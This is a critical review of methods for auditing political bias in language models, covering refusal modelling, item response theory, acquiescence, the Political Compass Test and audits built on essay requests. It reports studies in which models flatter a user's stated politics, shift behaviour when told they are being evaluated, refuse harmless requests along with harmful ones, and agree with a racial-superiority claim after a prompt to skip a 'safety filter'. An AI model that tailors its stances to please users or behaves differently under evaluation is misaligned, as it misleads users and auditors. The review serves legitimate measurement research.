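The first stage is a two-parameter model of whether a language model refuses, so θ is the language model's tendency to refuse. The second stage drops the refusals and fits a generalized partial credit model to the remaining answers, with a new θ for the language model's political position from left to right.

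Both formulas in the paper mistakenly have a minus sign in the denominator where the standard models have a plus. With a = 1, a model half a unit below b would have a 154% chance of refusing, and a model one unit above b would have a −158% chance. The second formula also conditions on all answers at or above a given level, while the partial credit model compares only neighboring answers. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since the researchers fitted the models with standard software.

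The refusal rates differed enormously. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows roughly how many of each model's 11,025 answers remained for the second stage:

| Model | Refused | Answers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 820 |
| Left-wing ChatGPT | 0.42% | 10,980 |
| Right-wing ChatGPT | 1.66% | 10,840 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 4,960 |
| Left-wing Llama | 3.54% | 10,630 |
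| Right-wing Llama | 12.56% | 9,640 |

In the second stage, both off-the-shelf models scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid ideological questions, and that earlier studies exaggerated their bias by forcing the models to choose an answer.

They have a good point about forced answers. If a model declines to take a side nine times out of ten, a questionnaire that allows only "agree" and "disagree" misrepresents what users see. But their results are weaker evidence that the models have little political lean.

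### What the refusal rates measure

The classifier also assigns "Prefer not to answer" to responses that aren't refusals, such as one that gives the arguments for each side of the abortion statement, because it has no other category for them. The 92.55% figure therefore shows that ChatGPT 3.5 rarely agreed or disagreed outright, but not that its responses were balanced.

The low refusal rates for the fine-tunes are also hard to interpret. Their training examples paired questions with opinionated answers of one or two sentences, which taught the models both to give opinions and which opinions to give. Fine-tuning on short, moderate opinions might have reduced refusals just as much. Without such a control, we can't treat a low refusal rate as a sign of ideology.

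Of the two Llama fine-tunes, the right-wing one refused more often, but it was trained on different data, with 33 examples instead of 16. The gap therefore does not show that Llama resists conservative views.

Both off-the-shelf models are also old by late-2026 standards, and refusal rates still vary widely between newer models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 72 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and 66 answered enough of it to be included. But when he asked nine leading models to vote on real Swiss referendums, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test.

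### The answers that remain

The second stage works well only if the answered statements are a fair sample of all the statements, given the model's lean. This is doubtful, because a model might agree that the state should provide healthcare for children but decline to discuss abortion. Its estimated θ would then depend mostly on the least controversial statements.

With so many refusals, the possible error is very large. Suppose half of ChatGPT's 820 or so answers were left-wing. The left-wing share of the full set could then be anywhere from 4%, if all the refused answers would have been right-wing, to 96%, if they would all have been left-wing. The true share is probably less extreme, but we can't tell from the second-stage data where in this range it lies.

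A refusal doesn't seem to hide an opinion from a user who accepts it, because the model arguably has no opinion until it writes one. But if another wording gets the model to answer, the auditor needs to know what that answer would be.

The scoring could also explain why the off-the-shelf models were near the middle. The researchers reverse-scored the 53 statements they considered left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would score near the middle. The scoring code also seems to contain mistakes. For example, it counts agreement as left-wing for the statement that migrants should be grateful to be allowed to stay, and as right-wing for the statement that the government should ensure similar economic opportunities for everyone. If the software allowed negative slopes, it could correct for these mistakes, but a simple average of the answers could not.

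Other studies handle missing answers differently, and each method has its own problems. Barmettler replaced missing answers with the midpoint of the answer scale. On a left-right scale from 0 to 100, a model that averaged 20 on the questions it answered would score 35 if it refused half of all the questions. Barmettler also tried other replacement values, and the models as a group remained left of the Swiss parliament's center.

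*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, excludes any survey question that at least one model refused completely. This keeps the comparison consistent, but one of the excluded questions asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale. People also declined to answer that question more often than any other.

Refusals can also remove some kinds of respondents from the data. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models filled in a sensitive questionnaire while playing 627 people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of them, more often when the person was a teenager or very religious. Analyzing only the completed questionnaires would underrepresent those groups. But the model refused in all three runs for only 17 people, so repeating the request would have recovered most of the missing data.

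### When a model refuses only one side

A two-stage model can miss a stance asymmetry. Suppose an auditor asks a language model for 100 essays supporting the left and 100 supporting the right. The language model refuses 40 of the first group and 80 of the second, and the essays it does write are equally good. The first stage estimates an overall refusal rate of 60%, and the second shows no lean in the essays, so neither stage detects that the language model wrote 60 essays for the left and 20 for the right.

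The auditor can detect this by treating the two sides as groups in the refusal model, as in a DIF test. In the example, the odds that the model writes the essay are 1.5 for the left and 0.25 for the right, so the odds ratio is 6. Wachter and colleagues report refusals by model and by statement but don't compare left-wing statements with right-wing ones.

Results from *Poli-Bias* show why the total refusal rate isn't enough. It used matched requests that differed in which country they concerned, and counted the pairs in which the model fully refused exactly one request:

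| Model | Answers refused | Pairs with one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B refused about twice as often as Qwen, but Qwen was about three times as likely to refuse only one request in a pair. The next step would be to check which country the refusals favored, because a model that refuses each side equally often at random is inconsistent but favors neither side.

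An auditor could also fit both stages together and estimate the correlation between a model's tendency to refuse and its political lean, which could show whether the models that refuse most also lean in a particular direction. But estimating this correlation requires many models, and Wachter and colleagues had six.

### Six models are not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a study needs at least five respondents per item. Their 105 statements therefore required 525 respondents, and they counted their 630 sets of answers as enough. But those sets came from only six models, and if each model counts as one respondent, the rule would allow only one statement.

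Survey researchers usually correct for clustered answers like these by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Here m is 105, so the 630 answers to a statement are equivalent to about 12 independent answers if ρ is 0.5, and about seven if ρ is 0.9.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) makes the same point about item response models in general. In its simulations, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Adding items, by contrast, made the estimates of each model's θ more precise.

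Wachter and colleagues therefore had enough statements to compare their six models, but far too few models to estimate each statement's parameters reliably. The first stage alone estimates 210 item parameters. In that stage, the statement about prioritizing economic growth over economic equality had the steepest slope for refusals, but a different statement could easily have ranked first with other models.

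The good fit of the first stage (an R² of 0.864) isn't very reassuring either, because the six models' refusal rates differ so much that knowing only which model wrote an answer explains about 60% of the variance in refusals.

The left-wing and right-wing fine-tunes supply about 88% of the answers behind the second-stage scale, while ChatGPT 3.5 supplies less than 2%. The scale therefore mainly measures what separates these particular fine-tunes, and a score between theirs isn't necessarily neutral.

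Wachter and colleagues name detecting differential item functioning (DIF) as an advantage of item response models and suggest comparing model families, but they report no DIF test. They give each statement the same parameters for all six models, which assumes no DIF. Their design is a reasonable start for a test, since it has a left-wing, a right-wing and an off-the-shelf version in each family. But with only three models per family, one unusual fine-tune could be mistaken for a difference between ChatGPT and Llama.

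### Fitting the model to more respondents

Researchers have fitted the same kind of item response model to far more language models using safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 chat models and eight benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items. A response counts as correct if the benchmark rewards it.

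With only 192 models for that many items, some slopes would grow without limit. The researchers therefore used priors, assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull back extreme estimates. To test the priors, they split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and checked how steep those items were in the other. Priors raised the share of their slope that the items kept from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests.

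Priors would also keep the slopes finite in a study of six models, but the slopes would then depend mainly on the researchers' assumptions.

The researchers also tried simpler and more complex item response models. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored equal slopes on seven of them. This suggests that slopes do vary between items, but most individual slopes remain uncertain even with this many language models. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless errors rarely helped.

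The main finding is that the safety benchmarks measure more than one trait. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but some of their criteria for choosing the number of factors favored two.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on benchmarks that reward refusal correlated negatively with scores on benchmarks that reward compliance (−0.67 to −0.77). Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. None of the benchmarks measured political lean, but these results support Wachter and colleagues' decision to treat refusal as a separate trait.

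The same study includes an experiment relevant to steering. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on one category of harm. They then looked for unusual patterns of answers, using a person-fit statistic set to flag 10% of normal models. It flagged 90% of the runs where the instruction covered one category, but only 35% of those where it covered every request. Comparing a model's θ with its earlier value detected 84% of the runs where the instruction covered every request.

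An instruction to favor one side on healthcare might produce a similar pattern in answers to a political questionnaire, while a general shift to the left would mostly change θ. But the experiment used blunt instructions, and a subtle lean would be harder to detect.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter models to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models on each. Their θ estimates ranked the language models almost exactly as the percentage of safe answers did. The two measures differed mainly among the highest-scoring models. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

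Item response models could help auditors distinguish between models that nearly always pass an even-handedness test. But the evidence for such distinctions is thin, because scores of 95.7% and 99.9% on a benchmark of 1,000 items differ by only 42 answers.

Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item parameters depend on which models are tested. A statement that sharply separates left-wing from right-wing fine-tunes might barely separate ordinary chat models.

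An auditor who can't get more models may be able to get more information from each one. Open models can provide the probability of each possible answer, which is more informative than a single choice. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models without them improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models without them. But many closed models don't provide probabilities, and when the researchers combined the two kinds of data from real leaderboards, the same models tended to get a higher θ from their answers than from their probabilities.

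### Using voters to calibrate the questions

Another solution is to use people's responses to learn how the questions work. Political scientists have long done this with legislators' votes, and they call the legislators' estimated positions ideal points. The standard model of these votes is again the two-parameter model, as *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) explains.

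Aldahoul and colleagues fitted this model to 46 policy questions answered by 60,000 American voters and 41 language models. With so many voters, the item parameters should be very precise, though they may not hold for the language models.

They used the inverse of the standard error of θ in the fitted model to measure how inconsistent each respondent's views were. This measure is questionable because it mostly reflects how close a respondent is to the middle. In a two-parameter model with known item parameters, the standard error depends only on the total of a respondent's answers, weighted by slope, so two respondents with the same weighted total get the same "inconsistency" even if one holds a much stranger combination of views.

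Their other measure has a similar limitation. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. The language models had an average variance of 0.60, and the median voter had a variance of about 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers were on one side, while 0.79 means about 73%. The models were therefore more one-sided than the typical voter, but the variance does not show whether their answers on the other side were concentrated on particular topics.

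The scores by topic are more useful for detecting stance asymmetries between topics. Across all the models and issues, about half of the positions were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

An auditor could separate Mistral Large's stance on policing from its general lean by checking whether it is still unusually conservative on policing when compared with voters who have the same overall θ. However, the 46 questions cover eight issue areas, or only about six questions per area, so one or two questions that the model interprets differently from voters could account for the result.

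## Experiments on wording, answer format and the asker's identity

If a model's answers to six questions about policing look conservative, an auditor still has to rule out that the way the questions were asked caused the result. The most direct way is to keep the issue the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the answer options or the identity of the person asking. Researchers have mostly done this with questionnaires in which the model agrees or disagrees with political statements.

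The equation for matched requests also works for questionnaires if P is the probability of agreeing and s is the side that a statement favors. Then α_m is a model's tendency to agree with any statement, and κ_k is a template's effect on that tendency. As before, λ_m is the model's overall lean, γ_mk is a template's effect on the gap between the sides, and η_mtk is an effect specific to one wording.

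### Early experiments with the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

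Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. All 12 included a version of GPT-3.5, and ten told the model to pick one of the four answers. Only three tested the robustness of their results in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

Five of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave at most one usable answer out of 62 when the prompt did not instruct them to choose. In a sample of 100 unusable responses, 63 argued both sides and only six were refusals. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but stopped answering when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The GPT-4 models still did not choose under nearly every version of the instruction.

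The researchers then tried ten versions of the opening question on the two models that answered most reliably. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B to 14.

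Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the chart under every wording, so the direction of their overall lean was more stable than its size. A shift in the whole score mainly reflects γ_mk, while a contradiction on one statement reflects η_mtk. The number of contradictions probably overstates the instability, because the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer. If a new wording lowers the probability of agreeing from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from agree to disagree.

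In the last experiment, the same two models wrote blog posts and opinion pieces that had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 usually agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but usually disagreed with them in its writing, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift toward the libertarian right, but the one-way pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that the models agreed less with everything when they wrote at length. Most of the test's social statements are authoritarian, so a general drop in agreement looks libertarian. If the models had mostly agreed with left-wing economic statements, agreement could fall mainly on those, which would look like a move to the right. The change of format would then have altered κ_k, with little change in either model's politics.

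### Separating agreement from opinion

Acquiescence is a response bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Survey researchers have long used reverse keying to detect it. For example, a questionnaire on neuroticism might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, so agreeing with both suggests acquiescence.

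Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their model of an answer x is:

x = m + k(θ − m) + c + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait, c is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the mean answer is F = θ + c on forward items and R = 2m − θ + c on reverse items. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

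θ = m + (F − R)/2

c = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and its mean answer is 4.0 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse items. Its trait is 0.2 above the midpoint and its response bias is 0.8.

If the forward items are left-wing statements and the reverse items are right-wing ones, this model leans slightly left and agrees with nearly everything. A questionnaire with only left-wing statements would place it 1.0 to the left of the midpoint, while one with only right-wing statements would place it 0.6 to the right.

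Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 chat models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who score high on a trait's forward-worded items should score low on its reverse-worded items, so the two means should be negatively correlated. On neuroticism the correlation was −0.82 for people but +0.68 for models. If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

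Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. Among open models, response bias was only weakly related to size. The ten proprietary models showed less response bias than the open models but more than the average person.

The study also covers 24 scales and tasks that measure willingness to take risks. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to different items agree) of 0.85 to 0.96. Most psychologists would take values that high as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced scales, the models' consistency fell to about zero. A high alpha on a one-sided political questionnaire would therefore give an auditor very little information.

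### What carries over to politics

The arithmetic works for any questionnaire with statements from both sides. In the equation for item bias, half the sum corresponds to α_m and half the difference to λ_m. The estimate of λ_m also reflects any imbalance between the two sets of statements. If the left-wing statements are mild and the right-wing ones are extreme, almost any respondent will seem to lean left.

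Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, so it is unknown whether response bias is as large on political statements. The bias was larger on the risk scales than on the personality scales, so it depends on the subject. They suggest that models may have seen more text about personality tests. If so, the Political Compass Test, which people discuss widely online, might produce less response bias than an obscure survey.

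The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models, so even if it held for politics, it wouldn't show that a left-wing lean common to all models was an artifact. If all 56 models leaned left by the same amount, the trait wouldn't vary, and response bias would explain 100% of the variation. Half the difference between the means, calculated for each model, would still show the lean.

### Do models say yes too often, or no?

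People usually err toward agreement, but some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested were biased toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. A general tendency to please is unlikely to explain both.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that models lean toward "no". He asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. One version offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" When Braun turned the English label questions into plain yes-or-no questions, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent label. He reports that they also favored "no" when it meant agreeing with the claim. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

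Braun's counts don't support a general bias toward "no". A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of "do you agree" and "do you disagree", so its share of yes answers should average 50% over the two forms. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o averaged 49% and the other four models averaged between 60% and 65%. By this measure, those four were biased toward "yes". Braun got the opposite result because he compared the number of "no" answers to "do you disagree" with the number of times the model had chosen the second label, although a "no" to that question is equivalent to the first label. The original questions also always listed the first label first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the drop when they became yes-or-no questions.

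*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from political questions, using a Swiss voting questionnaire that 192 members of parliament had answered. The base version of OLMo, an open model, answered no all 1,222 times, while the base version of Llama 3.1 70B answered yes 860 times. OLMo agreed far less often than the politicians on both the free market and redistribution, so an auditor who asked only about redistribution might have called it right-wing.

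### Holding the answer format steady

Haller and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of wording. They showed the model one politician's answers to 60 other questions and had it predict that politician's answer to the question of interest. They repeated this for every politician and subtracted the actual share of yes answers from the average predicted probability of yes. This closely resembles a DIF test that uses standardization, because the predicted and actual answers are matched on the politician's other answers. A gap on one question therefore means that the model's predictions differ from what people with those views say.

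Showing the model the politician's 60 answers made the gap vary less across 50 paraphrases of each question. For the largest Llama model, the standard deviation across paraphrases fell from 30 points to 12. Random answers lowered it to 20, so part of the improvement came from showing the model what an answer should look like. For the smaller chat models, random answers reduced the variation about as much as real ones.

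Stable answers don't guarantee a good measurement, since the most stable model in the study, the base version of OLMo, always said no. The method also changes what the auditor measures. A model that accurately predicts a Swiss politician's answers may still favor one side when a user asks for an essay and there is no politician's record to follow.

### Faults in the Political Compass Test

Response bias cancels out of a total score only if the questionnaire is balanced, and the Political Compass Test isn't. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified its statements by hand in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* and counted 36 that favor the right, 20 that favor the left and six that favor neither. On the social axis, 25 favor the right and 10 favor the left. They scored each answer from −2 (left) to +2 (right), so a model that always chose "agree" would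 average +0.26, and one that always chose "strongly disagree" would average −0.52.

The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42. They argue that the imbalance makes these left-wing scores more convincing, because a tendency to agree would make a model score further right. But a tendency to disagree would have the opposite effect, and disagreeing with everything could account for Llama 4 Maverick's score of −0.42. The other five models scored −1.10 or lower, which is too far left for that explanation.

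The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a regression, which predicted new scores almost perfectly. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about multinationals and monopolies, affects neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement therefore moves the economic score more, by 1.11 points on average, than the same change on a social statement moves the social score, by 0.47 points.

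A model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score near zero on economic questions and about 4.4 points from the center on social ones. Debevc and colleagues call the social score authoritarian, but that looks like a sign error, since rejecting a list of mostly authoritarian statements should produce a libertarian score.

The test's content also has problems. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that little documentation exists on how its creators developed or tested the statements, and that some statements are loaded or irrelevant ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). Debevc and colleagues add that the test has hardly changed since 2001, and that a score of zero doesn't necessarily match the average voter in any country today.

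*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a reasonable defense of using the test. It concedes that fixed answers miss much of what a model would write, but argues that the test allows large, consistent comparisons and that other questionnaires point in the same direction. One recent study placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). This is decent evidence of the direction of the average lean, much weaker evidence of its size, and almost no evidence of whether it is concentrated on a few topics.

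### Thirty prompts and two questionnaires

Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass Test with 27 statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They prepared three versions of each statement: the original, a rewording and a version that GPT-4 rewrote to express the opposite political view. They combined each version with ten introductions, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, mostly in free text, which another model classified as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

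For each side's statements, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then subtracted the left's result from the right's and divided by two. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 60% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest. The left's result is 0.6 and the right's is 0.2, so the final score is −0.2, slightly left. As before, taking half the difference cancels out the model's general readiness to agree. Half the sum, 0.4, would measure that readiness, but Faulborn and colleagues don't report it.

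The reversed statements are meant to separate α_m from λ_m, which works only if the two statements in each pair are equally extreme. One original statement favors a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Its opposite favors a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Most conservatives in a democracy would also reject the first and accept the second, so the same answers from a model are little evidence of where it falls between left and right.

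Comparing answers across the ten introductions gives an estimate of γ_mk. The effect of the introductions depended on the type of model. One base version of Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another. Chat models varied less, apart from GPT-3.5, and stayed on the left. No model was clearly on the right overall.

A model's measured stance depends on the questionnaire's choice of topics and statements. The Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey produced rankings of the 11 models with a Kendall correlation of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a correlation of 0.6 means that the two questionnaires ordered roughly 11 pairs differently. GPT-3.5 also looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey.

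Faulborn and colleagues illustrate how framing can matter with two statements on welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and also that the government should do more to provide for everyone. A person could hold both views, but a model that agrees with most statements would give the same answers, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

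### Which features of the prompt matter most

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They also varied the instructions, the introductory text, the order of the options, the answer symbols and the numerical precision of the model. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 that covered each setting about equally. They recorded the probability of each of the four options instead of collecting single answers.

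Language was one of the strongest influences and often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The answer symbols and the phrasing of the instructions also mattered, and the order of the options affected some social scores. Numerical precision had the smallest effect. Gemma 3 12B's economic score averaged −2.73, so changing the language could make it look noticeably more or less left-wing, but probably not right-wing.

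Each factor's effect on the total score estimates how much γ_mk varies, but the estimate also includes some of κ_k because the test is unbalanced. This effect can't be used to detect a language that changes only the answers on immigration.

An introduction that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" produced a clear case of artificial agreement. When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this introduction raised agreement on a scale from 0 to 3 by 1.32 steps for a claim of racial superiority, 1.22 for a claim that one-party states are more efficient, and 1.20 for the astrology statement. The astrology result shows that the effect is an artifact, since a shift toward authoritarian views alone would not raise agreement with astrology.

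The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near zero in every condition. Half of its individual answers pointed to the left on each axis, compared with about 70% for Gemma 3 27B. Guessing would also produce half, so an auditor could not conclude from the near-zero scores alone that the model is centrist.

The researchers also found that always taking a model's most likely answer makes results look more stable than they are, because the answers stop varying between repetitions but become more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Recording probabilities or sampling many answers avoids some of this sensitivity.

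Letting models reason first may affect scores more than the wording does. Qwen models scored about 1.9 points further left on the economy with a reasoning mode switched on than in the multiple-choice format, but this comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. In a larger comparison of written answers with and without the reasoning mode, the shift was only 0.33 points.

### Changing who is asking

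Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match its answers to the user's views. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that it affects political audits even when the prompt doesn't mention a user, because the model may guess who would ask such a question. In April 2026 they gave six models three questionnaires and collected 30,990 answers. The largest questionnaire came from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered each question. The researchers could therefore check whether a model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

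The only change to the 500 questions that divided the parties most was an added sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Asker | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, every model except GPT-4o moved to the right of center. Repeating the experiment gave nearly the same results, so random variation can't explain these shifts.

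In an item bias analysis, each asker is a template. An asker who shifts every answer equally changes γ_mk, and one who shifts answers on immigration more than on taxes also changes η_mtk. Törnberg and Schimmel report only the average effect of the asker, which is large, so their results don't show which topics it affects most.

### Accommodation, a ceiling or a lean?

The Republican introduction shifted answers to the right about eight times as far as the Democratic one shifted them to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel measured these shifts using the distance between each answer and the typical answers of the asker's party. They suggest that models answer by default as if the asker leans left, so identifying the asker as a Democrat changes little.

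To test this, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when no asker was stated, 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of their descriptions. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher barely changed their political answers, which fits the same theory.

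This evidence is suggestive, but a model might name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants because it treats that answer as correct. The models also placed an asker whose identity was not stated at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and it is somewhat surprising that a person so near the midpoint would want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

A ceiling effect explains much of the asymmetry without any assumption about an imagined asker. From a starting point of 70% to 77%, the share can rise by at most 30 points but can fall by 70 or more. Log odds allow for this difference. Using the middle of each range in the table, the Democratic introduction raises the log odds by about 1.1 and the Republican one lowers them by about 1.9, so the rightward shift is less than twice the leftward one. The factor of eight is also unstable because its denominator,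 the leftward shift, is close to zero. A related measure of that shift averaged 0.000 with four repetitions per question.

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge the ceiling but cite a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model started and how far right it moved. They argue that models with a firm ideology should have moved less. With only six models, the correlation just misses significance at the 5% level. It is also partly a product of the calculation, because the shift is the new score minus the starting score. If all the models had given a Republican the same answers as each other, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

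The best evidence for a real lean comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student with civics homework on the 30 most divisive questions. The answers to the retiree and the ordinary American moved away from the answers to the Democrats only about 7% as far as the answers to the conservative Republican did, and the answers to the student hardly changed. If the models gave left-wing answers mainly to suit an imagined academic, their answers to the retiree should have changed much more. The models therefore lean left for several kinds of asker who haven't stated their politics, though much less for one identified as a conservative Republican.

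Averaging over partisan askers gives a similar result. The middle of the range is 89% for the Democrat and about 29% for the Republican. Their average is 59%, which still leans Democratic but is much closer to even than the 74% with no asker stated. This comparison assumes that the two introductions are equally strong, which nobody has established.

The models might also have read the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes telling a model "I am" from telling it "You are". Törnberg and Schimmel's wording is clearly the first kind, but a model could still take it as a hint about the desired content. They also introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which is harder to mistake for a request to play a role. This also moved the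 answers to the right, though by less. The models therefore do seem to accommodate the asker to some extent, but role-playing may account for part of the full 28 to 62 points.

Few users announce their party before asking a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* instead reveals the user's politics through opinions the user expresses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares biographical details with two other political cues in a prompt, contested terms and loaded premises. An auditor who suspects a lean on healthcare could cross all these cues with the two sides of several issues, and check whether the gap between sides shrinks as much on healthcare as on the other issues when the asker is Republican.

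## Audits that request opposing positions

Several large audits collect essays, articles and arguments, because people rarely ask a chatbot whether it strongly agrees with a statement and are more likely to ask it to write something. The audits' headline scores range from nearly perfect to very poor, sometimes for the same model.

### What models write when nobody names a side

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the largest of these audits, *IssueBench*, from real users' requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, kept the political ones and grouped them into 212 issues, from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars. Annotators then turned users' requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that favored a side. They kept the original spelling, including errors such as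 "poeem".

Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every issue, framing and template gives about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from late 2024, with five responses per prompt. Another model classified each response on a five-point scale from purely positive to purely negative, or as a refusal. It sometimes mixed up the "purely" and "mostly" labels, but almost never classified a positive text as negative.

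Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a consistent stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category. With the neutral framing, every model had a consistent stance on more than 70% of the issues, but this includes consistently neutral stances. GPT-4o-mini was consistently neutral on 69 issues, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Some of the negative stances are uncontroversial, since the list includes 25 issues such as murder and white supremacy.

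GPT-4o-mini was reliably neutral about the ethics of abortion but reliably positive about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. The wording of the prompts could explain part of this difference. Four of the five issues on which the model was most reliably neutral have "ethics" or "impact" in their names, while none of the five most positive issues does. Those words encourage a balanced discussion. An auditor could check this explanation by asking about "legal abortion" and "the ethics of gender-inclusive language".

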